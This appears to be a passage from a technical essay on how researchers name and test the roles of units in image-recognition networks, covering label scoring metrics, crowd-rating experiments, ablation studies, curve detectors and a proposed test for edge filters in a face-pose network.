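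LINE needs only the unit's responses, not the network's weights. It can be applied to any layer, although Zaigrajew and colleagues focused their experiments on the deeper ones. Parts of it would suit a face-pose network badly. Its prompts ask for a "realistic photo" of the concept from varying angles, but a realistic photo of a vertical edge contains many other edges. If some pictures show a face from the left and others from the right, averaging the responses would also hide a preference for one side, unless the language model included the direction in the concept's name.

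Describing a unit in free text doesn't make its name more reliable. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises earlier naming methods because they can't tell whether a unit encodes the concept they name. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) bases each description on at most five strongly activating samples and instructs the language model not to hedge. Five samples rarely justify that much confidence, so it is very important to test the name afterwards.

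### Checking the scores

Researchers score labels in many ways, and some of the scores barely change when the label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 18 scores into one framework. Each score compares a list of the unit's responses to a set of images with a list of how well each image fits the label.

They give the example of a unit that is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the correct name is "pet". The table uses precision and recall as defined above. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the name as the prediction and the response as the thing to predict.

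| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, checking whether its top images fit a name measures only precision, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". Another test is to generate pictures from a name and check whether they activate the unit, but this measures only recall, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". IoU scores "pet" highest because it penalises both names that are too broad and names that are too narrow.

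Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The first randomly deletes half of the correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores, only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both checks. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

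One of the scores that failed is the AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random other image does. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and a unit detects it perfectly, so the AUC is 1. Deleting half of the labels moves 0.5% of the images into the "other" group, where they make up only one image in 199. The AUC falls only to 0.997, whereas the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 because half of the images the unit responds to are no longer labelled with the concept.

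On ResNet50, an object-recognition network, LINE's names had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for three other methods. Part of this lead may come from how the test works, because LINE picks the name whose generated pictures excite the unit most, and the AUC also uses generated pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured one of the scores that passed the checks, the correlation between the unit's responses and how well each image fits the name according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For LINE, this correlation was only 0.081. On a version of ResNet50 trained on scenes, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect (0.94 against 0.84) but a lower correlation (0.036 against 0.057).

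A name can be correct even if its correlation with the unit's responses is low. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand and raises the unit's response by five standard deviations on average, the correlation is only about 0.16. Noise in SigLIP's judgements can lower it further. But a correlation of 0.081 means the name accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's responses, so it describes very little of what the unit does on ordinary images.

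The choice of test images can spoil even a score that passes the checks. *Multimodal Model Diffing* uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* computes the F1 score from held-out samples that activate the unit and from random ones. This can inflate the score if all the active samples come from near the top of the unit's range. For the butterfly unit, about 98% of such samples would show monarchs, compared with about 0.2% of the random ones, and with equal numbers of each the F1 score would be about 0.99. Over all 721,536 photographs, with the same threshold, the precision is 0.98 but the recall is only 0.05, so the F1 score is 0.09.

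## Experiments with human observers: agreement and prediction

If a visual role label is good, other people who see the same evidence should choose a similar label, and the evidence should help them predict the unit's response to a new image. Researchers have tested both, mostly on networks that recognise objects or scenes.

### Naming units by crowd

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name the units of two networks with AlexNet's design. One was trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes.

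For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the regions that contributed to its response. The worker typed a description of what the regions had in common, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the description to one of six classes: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check attention, the set included three images with strongly negative responses, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit their answers.

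To find the regions, Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of each image, one at a time, at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the response changed. After the fifth convolutional layer of the scene network, the region that affected the response was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide.

The precision of a name was the share of images that the worker accepted as fitting it. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%. Among these, the early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The object network had more units for simple elements and object parts than the scene network, which had more for whole objects and scenes. But 115 of the 256 units after the scene network's fifth layer did not detect objects.

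The trend supports the usual practice of giving low-level names to early filters, since the workers could type any name. The precision of a single name is weaker evidence, because the same worker chose the name and judged the fit, which favours vague names. Suppose a unit's top 60 images all show stripes, 40 horizontal and 20 vertical. A worker who types "lines" accepts all 60, a precision of 100%, but one who types "horizontal lines" accepts only 40, or 67%, and the unit misses the cut-off.

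### How far raters agree

Zhou and colleagues give no figure for how often two workers chose the same name for a unit. A common measure for this is Cohen's kappa, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists for checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units that two people label the same way, and $p_e$ is the share they would label the same way by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

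The correction for chance matters a lot for early filters, because people call so many of them edge detectors. Suppose two people each label 80% of a network's units "edge", 10% "colour" and 10% "texture", and they agree on 70% of the units. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.12, so they agree on which units are edge detectors only slightly more often than they would by chance.

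Raters also make mistakes when they are given the name and only have to say whether it fits an image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had nine Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 300 images and found an error rate of about 13%, even though they had deliberately chosen unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". I expect more errors for "texture", which people define in different ways.

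An error rate of 13% is most harmful when the concept is rare. If it appears in 100 of 10,000 images, one worker would correctly mark 87 of these and wrongly mark 1,287 others, so only 6% of the marked images would contain it. A majority vote among several workers helps, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that Bayes' rule works better. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. For a concept with a prior probability of 1%, three "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to 75%, but two out of three raise it only to 6%, although a majority vote would count both cases as "yes".

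Oikarinen and colleagues needed accurate answers because they wanted to test names over a unit's whole range of responses, by estimating the correlation between those responses and the presence of the concept across all images. Earlier crowd studies had shown raters only the top images. Having three workers check every image would cost about $600 for a single name, and a small random sample often contains no example of a rare concept. They therefore picked images more often if the unit's response and SigLIP's guess suggested that the images would affect the correlation, then weighted the results to correct for the biased selection. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling. Together with Bayes' rule, it cut the estimated cost of their main study from $108,000 to $720.

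The study compared methods for naming units in two vision networks. Linear Explanations did best overall. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, instead of giving it one name.

### Predicting which image excites a unit

People can also show that they understand a unit without naming it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that excite a unit of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that drive its response as low as possible. Participants had to choose which of two new photographs, shown alongside them, excites the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

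In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs as examples and 82 ± 4% with synthetic maximising and minimising images. With no examples, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Assuming that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic images.

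A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, tested how much the number of examples matters. With a single exciting image, participants scored 73% for a photograph and 64% for a maximising image. With nine exciting and nine minimising images, the scores were 91% and 72%. Experts did no better than lay people. Someone who names a filter from one maximising image, as Gravity Jack did, has much less evidence than participants in these experiments usually had.

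When asked how they had decided, participants often mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and orientations, but these cues were not always easy to see in the synthetic images. One unit in the lowest layer tested seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Borowski and colleagues found this distinction surprisingly clear in the photographs and surprisingly unclear in the synthetic images, although participants scored similarly, with eight of the ten answering correctly for the photographs and seven for the synthetic images. Maximising images may therefore be an unreliable guide to which units detect edges.

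For several units, Borowski and colleagues could not tell how participants had found the right answer. People can evidently match images without a good name for what the images have in common.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Matching whole photographs doesn't show which part of a photograph excites the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore took a photograph that excited a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the response most, and the other had it where it left the response highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

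The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1 and five kinds of example, with 50 crowd workers for each kind. Workers who saw no examples scored 60 ± 3%. Those who saw maximising images scored 67 ± 4%, and those who saw other kinds of example, including ordinary photographs, scored 66% to 67%. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher.

The *Understanding AI from the Inside* survey defines the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it. By that measure, the maximising images improved accuracy by seven percentage points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without any examples. So people learned only a little about what excites the units, and maximising images did not isolate the cause better than photographs did.

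Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often people made the same choices. The average kappa was at most 0.40. If two people each choose both sides equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means they make the same choice in 70% of trials. Participants who saw maximising images were relatively inconsistent with one another.

People agreed more with a program that predicts where viewers look in a picture than with each other, even though the program had no information about the unit. Some of the agreement between people may therefore come from shared ideas about which part of a photograph matters. Two people who both call a filter an "eye detector" may share a habit of looking at eyes.

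### Comparing models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task of choosing between two photographs to test whether units in larger networks are easier to understand. One might expect them to be, since a network with more units can give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like a person's. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

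More than 1,900 crowd workers took part. For each model and kind of example, 63 people passed the quality checks, and 30 judged each unit. With photographs as examples, all nine models scored about 80%, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Maximising images were again less helpful than photographs in every model tested with them. One network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input scored higher with maximising images than its ordinary version did, but photographs still worked better.

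Early layers were also not generally easier to interpret than late ones. Only the two models trained with CLIP showed a strong trend, and in both the later layers were easier. But Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutional layers because people can inspect those filters directly, so the results don't cover the layer in which edge and colour labels are most common.

The scores for single units are rough. A score of 80% from 30 answers has a margin of error of about 14 points. The study is much better for comparing models than for deciding which of two units is easier to understand.

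### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit of a network with people is expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs q, it calculates the average similarity s to the exciting examples E⁺ and subtracts the average similarity to the minimising examples E⁻:

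$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

The difference between Δ for the exciting photograph q⁺ and Δ for the other photograph q⁻ then determines the probability of a correct choice:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-))}}$$

The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs. The paper gives α as 0.16, but the similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with that value p could never exceed about 0.65, well below the scores the paper reports. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it. In that case, Δ values of 0.2 and −0.1 give a probability of 87%.

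The program's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for whole models. Random variation in the human answers would limit the single-unit correlation to 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. In a new experiment with 236 participants, people did best on the "easy" units and worst on the "hard" ones, as predicted.

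According to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), the program scored over 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost around a billion dollars with human participants. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. In a ResNet50 tracked through training, the average score rose sharply during the first pass through the images and then fell steadily while accuracy improved. A face-pose network with a very low error could therefore be harder to label than a mediocre one, though nobody has checked this.

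*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes related scores, including one for how easily people can see what a unit's example images share and one for whether the images show several distinct things. It also compares the scores with people's judgements in user studies.

### Extreme responses and correct names

These prediction tests use a very small part of a unit's range. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, the strongly activating photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the other was among the 20 with the lowest responses. A participant who can tell these apart may not know how the unit responds to the photographs in between.

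In their study of nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two of them by choosing new photographs that produced less extreme responses, while keeping the examples the same. At the first step, the exciting photographs came from the 99th percentile, which in the CMU set would be about the sixth strongest of the 624. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were maximising images. Units that were easy in the original task did not necessarily stay easy. As far as they could tell, this was not because the units respond to something different at lower levels, since the responses they plotted tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top.

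They defend the original task as close to what researchers do in practice, which is to look at the images that most excite a unit and form an idea of what it detects. I think this is a fair defence of extreme images as a source of hypotheses. If people can't see what distinguishes a unit's strongest images from its weakest, they have little chance of finding a good label. But a high score means only that people can see a difference, and any label they base on it still needs testing on ordinary images.

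A high score also doesn't show that a label is correct, because participants never have to give one. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would mostly show birds, and a participant who thought it detected beaks would still choose the photograph of a bird and be right. The automated version is stronger evidence of this, because it predicts human scores about as well as possible just by comparing how similar the images look, without using any labels. In a face-pose network, someone could match left-facing heads with left-facing heads and never discover that the unit responds to the border between hair and wall.

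How the response is measured also matters. Borowski and colleagues averaged each map before ReLU. For a first-layer edge filter whose weights sum to zero, that average is close to zero for every photograph, as it is for textures, so it is better to average after ReLU when using this task on such filters.

None of these experiments tested colour, edge or texture labels on a face-pose network. The CMU photographs would suit a small test. Two people could label each unit independently, using photographs of ten of the 20 subjects, and kappa would measure their agreement. New participants would then see only the label and choose which of two photographs of another subject excites the unit more, with pairs drawn from the whole range of responses. Some participants would unknowingly receive the label of a different unit. If they did just as well as those with the right label, the label would not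 help predict the unit's responses, even if the two people who chose it had agreed perfectly.

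## Interventions: removing filters and rebuilding their computation

People can name a filter correctly and predict its responses well without knowing whether the network needs it. Photographs, tuning curves and crowd experiments are used to study what a filter responds to, because they measure its activation as the image changes. To find out what the network uses the filter for, researchers alter the filter itself and measure the effect on the network's output.

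What a filter detects and whether it affects the pose estimate are separate questions. A correctly labelled edge detector may have no effect on the estimate, and a filter whose removal worsens the estimates for left-facing heads may be responding to ears or to hair against a wall.

### Three ways to switch off a unit

Ablation replaces a unit's output with a value that doesn't depend on the current photograph. Zero ablation sets the whole activation map to zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over many photographs. Resampling ablation uses the unit's map from another photograph, chosen at random.

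For example, a unit might output 10 on half of all photographs and 6 on the rest. If a unit in the next layer subtracts 7 from that output and applies ReLU, it normally gives 3 or 0.

| Ablation | Value the next unit receives | Next unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 or 6, depending on the photograph | 3 or 0, depending on the photograph |
| Zero | 0 | Always 0 |
| Mean | 8 | Always 1 |
| Resampling | 10 or 6, at random | 3 or 0, at random |

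All three methods remove the information in the unit's output about the current photograph. Zero ablation also removes the part of the output that is always present, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps that part, but the mean it substitutes is 8, which the unit never produces. Resampling uses only realistic values, but a single random draw is weak evidence, so researchers repeat it many times.

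Resampling can also test what kind of information the network uses from a unit. Replacing the unit's map with one from another person in the same pose keeps the pose information but removes the information about the original person. If accuracy stays about the same after these replacements but falls when the maps come from other poses, the network is using the unit for pose.

The least damaging ablation method depends on the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared zero and mean ablation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mean ablation did significantly more damage, so they used zeros afterwards. ReLU may be the reason. If a unit outputs 100 on 1% of images and 0 on the others, its mean is 1. Zero ablation then changes the unit's output on only 1% of the images,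 while mean ablation changes it on all of them.

### When two units do the same job

Redundancy can completely hide a unit's contribution. Suppose units A and B both output 10 at the same edge, and a later unit needs a total of at least 5. Removing either one leaves 10, so testing one unit at a time would give both an importance of zero, although the network fails when both are missing.

Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, which switches off random units during training, can lead a network to store the same information in several units, making it less sensitive to the loss of any one. Their networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. Gravity Jack's face-pose network also has a dropout layer, so removing a single unit from the layer it acts on might have little visible effect.

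Removing units in groups gets around this, but a layer of 32 units has over four billion possible groups. Game theory has a method for sharing credit among members of a team, and Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, take a game-theoretic approach to the functions of neural units. The standard measure of this kind is the Shapley value. Imagine starting with all n units switched off and switching them on one by one, in some order π. If v(S) is the network's accuracy with the set S switched on, and $P_{\pi,i}$ is the set of units that come before unit i, then the unit's share is

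$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(P_{\pi,i})\right]$$

Whichever of A and B comes first restores the answer, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. A real network has far too many orders to try them all, but a random sample gives an estimate of each unit's credit.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units with the clearest labels were also the most important ones. If they were, naming them would explain much of what a network does. They used a dense network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured each unit's selectivity for its best class with the index of averages described earlier, then set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss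 on test images rose.

In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important, mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that most activate them, may be misleading.

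Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but also measured each class separately. They removed single units from networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The images that most strongly activated one AlexNet unit showed beds, and removing that unit mainly reduced accuracy on scenes with beds. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

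Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 for the same kinds of scene. They measured accuracy on a class by how well the network distinguished it from all the others, where guessing would score 50%. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

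| Units removed | Accuracy over all 365 classes | Accuracy on particular classes |
|---|---|---|
| One "bed" unit (Zhou and colleagues) | 50.6% to 50.4% | Youth hostel down 23 points, bedroom down 15 |
| The 20 most important of 512 for "ski resort" (Bau and colleagues) | 53.3% to 52.6% | Ski resort 81.4% to 53.5% |
| The other 492 (Bau and colleagues) | 53.3% to 2.1% | Ski resort 81.4% to 77.7% |

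The pattern for ski resorts held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

The overall figures hide these losses because of simple arithmetic. With equally many test images per class, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so the change in it is

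$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta A_k$$

With K = 365 classes, a network that can no longer recognise one class loses at most 100/365 = 0.27 points of overall accuracy. Removing the bed unit lowers accuracy on its two worst-affected classes by 23 and 15 points, which together reduce overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The results of Morcos and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity predicts its largest loss on any one class fairly well, but doesn't predict the overall loss.

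The same arithmetic shows that the 20 ski-resort units also help the network recognise other scenes. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and the score of 53.5% after the units are removed means that it recognises about 7%. A 56-point drop on one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.15 points, but overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so most of the loss was on other scenes. This fits another of Bau and colleagues' findings, that units that best match a named concept tend to be important for many classes.

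Overall accuracy conceals less in a face-pose network with only four poses than in one with many classes, because each pose counts for a quarter of it. But gains can still cancel losses, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports from earlier work on class-selective units. Suppose that removing a unit makes the network answer "left" more often, so that its accuracy rises from 80% to 95% on left-facing heads and falls from 95% to 90% on the others. If a quarter of the heads face left, the gain is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 percentage points and the loss is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 points, so overall accuracy stays the same.

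Looking for the worst class among hundreds can also exaggerate a unit's role. Zhou and colleagues had 50 test images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a removal made 5% of the answers switch between right and wrong at random, the worst-affected class would still lose about 10 points of accuracy. With 200 images for each scene class, the largest loss from chance would be about 5 points, too little to explain the waterfall result. Bau and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking the units on training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. Zhou and colleagues compared removing the five most informative units for a class, which lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, with removing random units, which had almost no effect.

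Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but another network might work without selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity during training. Networks didn't need to learn selectivity, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. The later paper *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* suggests that selectivity does help learning in the first passes through the training images.

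None of this directly concerns edge filters, which can have low class selectivity simply because every class of photograph contains edges. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't measure selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a more relevant result from Ukita, who found in 2018 that removing units with high orientation selectivity harmed image classification more than removing those with low orientation selectivity. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that matter for most classes, some that matter for specific classes and some that don't matter at all. An early edge filter probably matters for most classes, which would make it important without tying it to any one pose.

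Researchers can also switch units on. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues added doors to buildings by activating 20 "door" units. The same activation could put a door where a window had been but not in the sky, so the units' effect depends on the surrounding part of the picture. The units are active before the picture exists, so it would be wrong to call them "door detectors".

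### Knocking units out of a face-recognition network

The small face-recognition network from the first section has 23 convolutional units, in layers of 5, 8 and 10. Lo and colleagues ranked the units by prediction gradients and tested the ranking by removing units. For each of five people, they set the ten strongest units to zero one after another, keeping the earlier ones at zero. They then did the same with the 20 weakest.

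A prediction gradient is only a rough forecast of what a knock-out will do. If o is a unit's output and y is the score for the correct person, setting o to zero changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx -\,o\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}$$

A unit with an output of 0.1 and a gradient of 5 changes the score by about 0.5, while a unit with an output of 2 and a gradient of 1 changes it by about 2. The ranking used only the gradient, so it would put these two units in the wrong order.

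The ranking nevertheless separated the units well. Removing the ten strongest units for any of the five people made the network fail almost completely on everybody, while removing the ten weakest left its overall error below 25%, compared with 4.88% for the intact network. Both versions had 13 units left, so the number of missing units can't explain the difference. The test used all 165 photographs, including the three quarters used for training, so it partly measures the damaged network's memorization of those photographs.

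The knock-outs are weaker evidence that each person has their own important units. The network stopped recognising person 12 after losing four units and person 10 after losing eight. In the published ranking, the top four units for person 12 are four of the five units in the first layer. Removing them leaves the later layers with a single map to work from, and the unit that produces it is among the eight weakest for four of the five people. For person 10, only three of the top eight units are in the first layer. The difference between these two people may therefore reflect where the missing units were rather than what they detected.

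The order of the errors supports the same conclusion. When Lo and colleagues removed the strongest units for person 7, the network began to misidentify other people before person 7. They compared strong units with weak ones, but not with random sets that take the same number of units from each layer, which would have separated a unit's importance from that of its layer.

### Curve detectors, the most fully tested label

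The most thorough tests of a visual label are on ten units of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. A curve is only one step more complicated than an edge, and a program can draw as many curves as a researcher needs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) first divides the label into four claims: the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that often accompanies them; they respond to a wide variety of curves, whatever the colour, brightness or texture; they have no unrelated second role; and together they cover every orientation.

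For one of the ten units, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into four groups without seeing the unit's responses: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, or a curve in a clearly different orientation. The groups corresponded well to the strength of the response, but strong responses are very rare, and the unit does not respond to 89% of its inputs. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each response by its size. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total output.

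They attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noise, partly because pictures of the unit's inputs revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That evidence is somewhat circular, because the pictures show what would excite the earlier units that drove the response, and many of those units detect lines and small curves themselves. If these units responded to something else by mistake, the pictures could still show a curve.

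Drawn curves are a cleaner test. The best ones raised the unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Corners produced a weaker response than curves, and the response rose as the corners were gradually rounded off. But barely visible changes in a curve could change the response by several standard deviations, so even a well-supported label predicts individual responses poorly.

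The ten units also leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Units that respond to two curves at once help fill these gaps. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find curve features at orientations that no single unit responds to. Each of these features is spread over several units, so removing one unit wouldn't remove the feature.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments for the label. For each argument, the right-hand column below gives a result that would have counted against the label.

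| Test | Result | What would have counted against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising images | Curves every time | An image of something else |
| Photographs at different response levels | Clear curves at the top, flawed ones below | Strong responses to images without curves |
| Drawn curves, lines and corners | Strong responses only to curves near the right orientation | Equally strong responses to lines or corners |
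| Rotated photographs | One unit fades as the next one takes over | Responses that don't depend on the angle |
| Incoming weights | Positive weights from earlier curve units, arranged along a curve | Large weights from unrelated units |
| Use by later units | Circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Later units that have nothing to do with curves |
| Hand-written weights | Responses much like those of the trained units | Clearly different responses |

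For the last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, following their explanation of how curve detection works. In *Curve Circuits*, they compared these hand-written units with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they respond similarly across a range of sizes and orientations. Setting the weights is much harder than choosing a name, because a vague explanation doesn't specify any weights. The similarity shows that the explanation is sufficient to produce the responses. It doesn't show whether the rest of the network can work with the hand-written units, which researchers can check by substituting them for the trained units and measuring classification accuracy.

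Most of these tests concern what the units respond to. Maximising images do establish a causal link, as Olah and colleagues say, but only from the image to the unit, not from the unit to the network's answer. More recent work on curve detectors can have the same limit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) draws curves at many angles and plots only the largest response at each angle, so a feature that responds to one particular curvature produces the same plot as one that responds to all curvatures.

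An intervention in the same network is more relevant to head pose. *Zoom In* describes two mirrored pathways through three layers of InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, then combine in units that respond to heads facing either way. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify right-facing animals, but he gives no error rates. A full test would report error rates for animals facing each way and repeat the experiment with the left-facing detector removed.

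### A small classifier explained unit by unit

The researcher Stephen Casper set a public challenge that tested a more complete explanation. He released a small convolutional network that sorts handwritten digits into two classes and gave one digit image as a clue, but kept the sorting rule secret. Entrants had to discover the rule and explain how the network applies it.

The clue was an image of a "1". The winning explanation was that the network puts a digit in class 1 if it closely resembles either that image or its inverse, with black and white exchanged, and in class 0 otherwise. If x is the digit and c is the clue image, the resemblance score is

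$$s(x)=\sum_i x_i\,(c_i-0.5)$$

High scores mean a resemblance to the "1", and low scores mean a resemblance to its inverse. Assigning class 0 to scores between −17,305 and −7,762 reproduced 96.2% of the network's answers, and Casper confirmed the rule. The network itself classified 95.6% of its test images correctly.

The solvers then assigned a role to each of the 200 units in the layer just before the output: 48 respond to resemblance to the "1", 31 to resemblance to its inverse, and 121 are inactive. Zero ablation was misleading because the 31 inverse units lower the score for class 1 when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero pushed almost every digit into class 1. The solvers therefore set each unit to the lowest value it reaches on any image.

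With this change, removing each group had the effect expected from its label. On digits resembling the inverse, removing the 31 units reduced performance to chance, while removing the 48 made hardly any difference. On digits resembling the "1", the results were reversed. General damage to the network couldn't produce this pattern, because it would harm both kinds of digit.

Finally, the solvers replaced the outputs of all 200 units at once. They used values from random images for the supposedly inactive units, and for the others, values from images on which, according to the explanation, those units should behave the same way. The network kept 93% to 94% of its original answers, compared with about 50% if the replacements had destroyed all the information.

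This test could have failed in several ways, for example if the "inactive" units had contributed to the answers. But the solvers chose the replacement images using their own resemblance score, so another rule that sorts the digits in nearly the same order would also have passed. About 6% of the answers changed. The explanation also does not cover what the convolutional filters in the earlier layers do.

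### A test for an edge detector in a face-pose network

The same kind of claim could be tested on the CMU photographs. The network would have four outputs (left, right, up and straight) and would be trained on ten of the 20 people and tested on the other ten, which leaves about 312 test photographs, or 78 per pose. Suppose the first layer has 32 units, eight of them with weights that fit the definition of a vertical-edge detector.

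1. **Write down a prediction.** Turning the head sideways moves mostly vertical boundaries, such as the one between cheek and hair. Removing the vertical-edge units should therefore cause more confusion among left, right and straight than between up and straight.
2. **Remove the eight units one at a time and then together.** Removing them together guards against redundancy. Resample their maps from random photographs, repeat this many times, and count the errors separately for each pose. Record how far the correct pose's score is ahead of the next highest, too, because this can reveal damage that is too small to change an answer.
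3. **Remove random sets of eight from the other 24 units.** Some of the sets should have weights of about the same total size as the edge units, because Zhou and colleagues found that this size predicts both overall and single-class losses.
4. **Remove the horizontal-edge units.** If the labels explain how the network uses these filters, this should harm "up" more than "left" and "right".
5. **Rebuild the eight units.** Replace their weights with plain derivative filters of the same orientation, polarity and strength, and keep the original biases.

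Interpreting the damage requires a comparison with random sets of filters. If removing the edge units raises the error on left-facing heads from 5% to 40%, that would be strong evidence that the network relies on vertical edges only if removing random sets raises the error much less. If random sets raise it to 38%, nearly all of the damage comes from losing a quarter of the first layer, regardless of which filters are removed.

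Gravity Jack's smaller network and the pruning by John and colleagues can't replace this test, because neither group removed filters according to a visual label.

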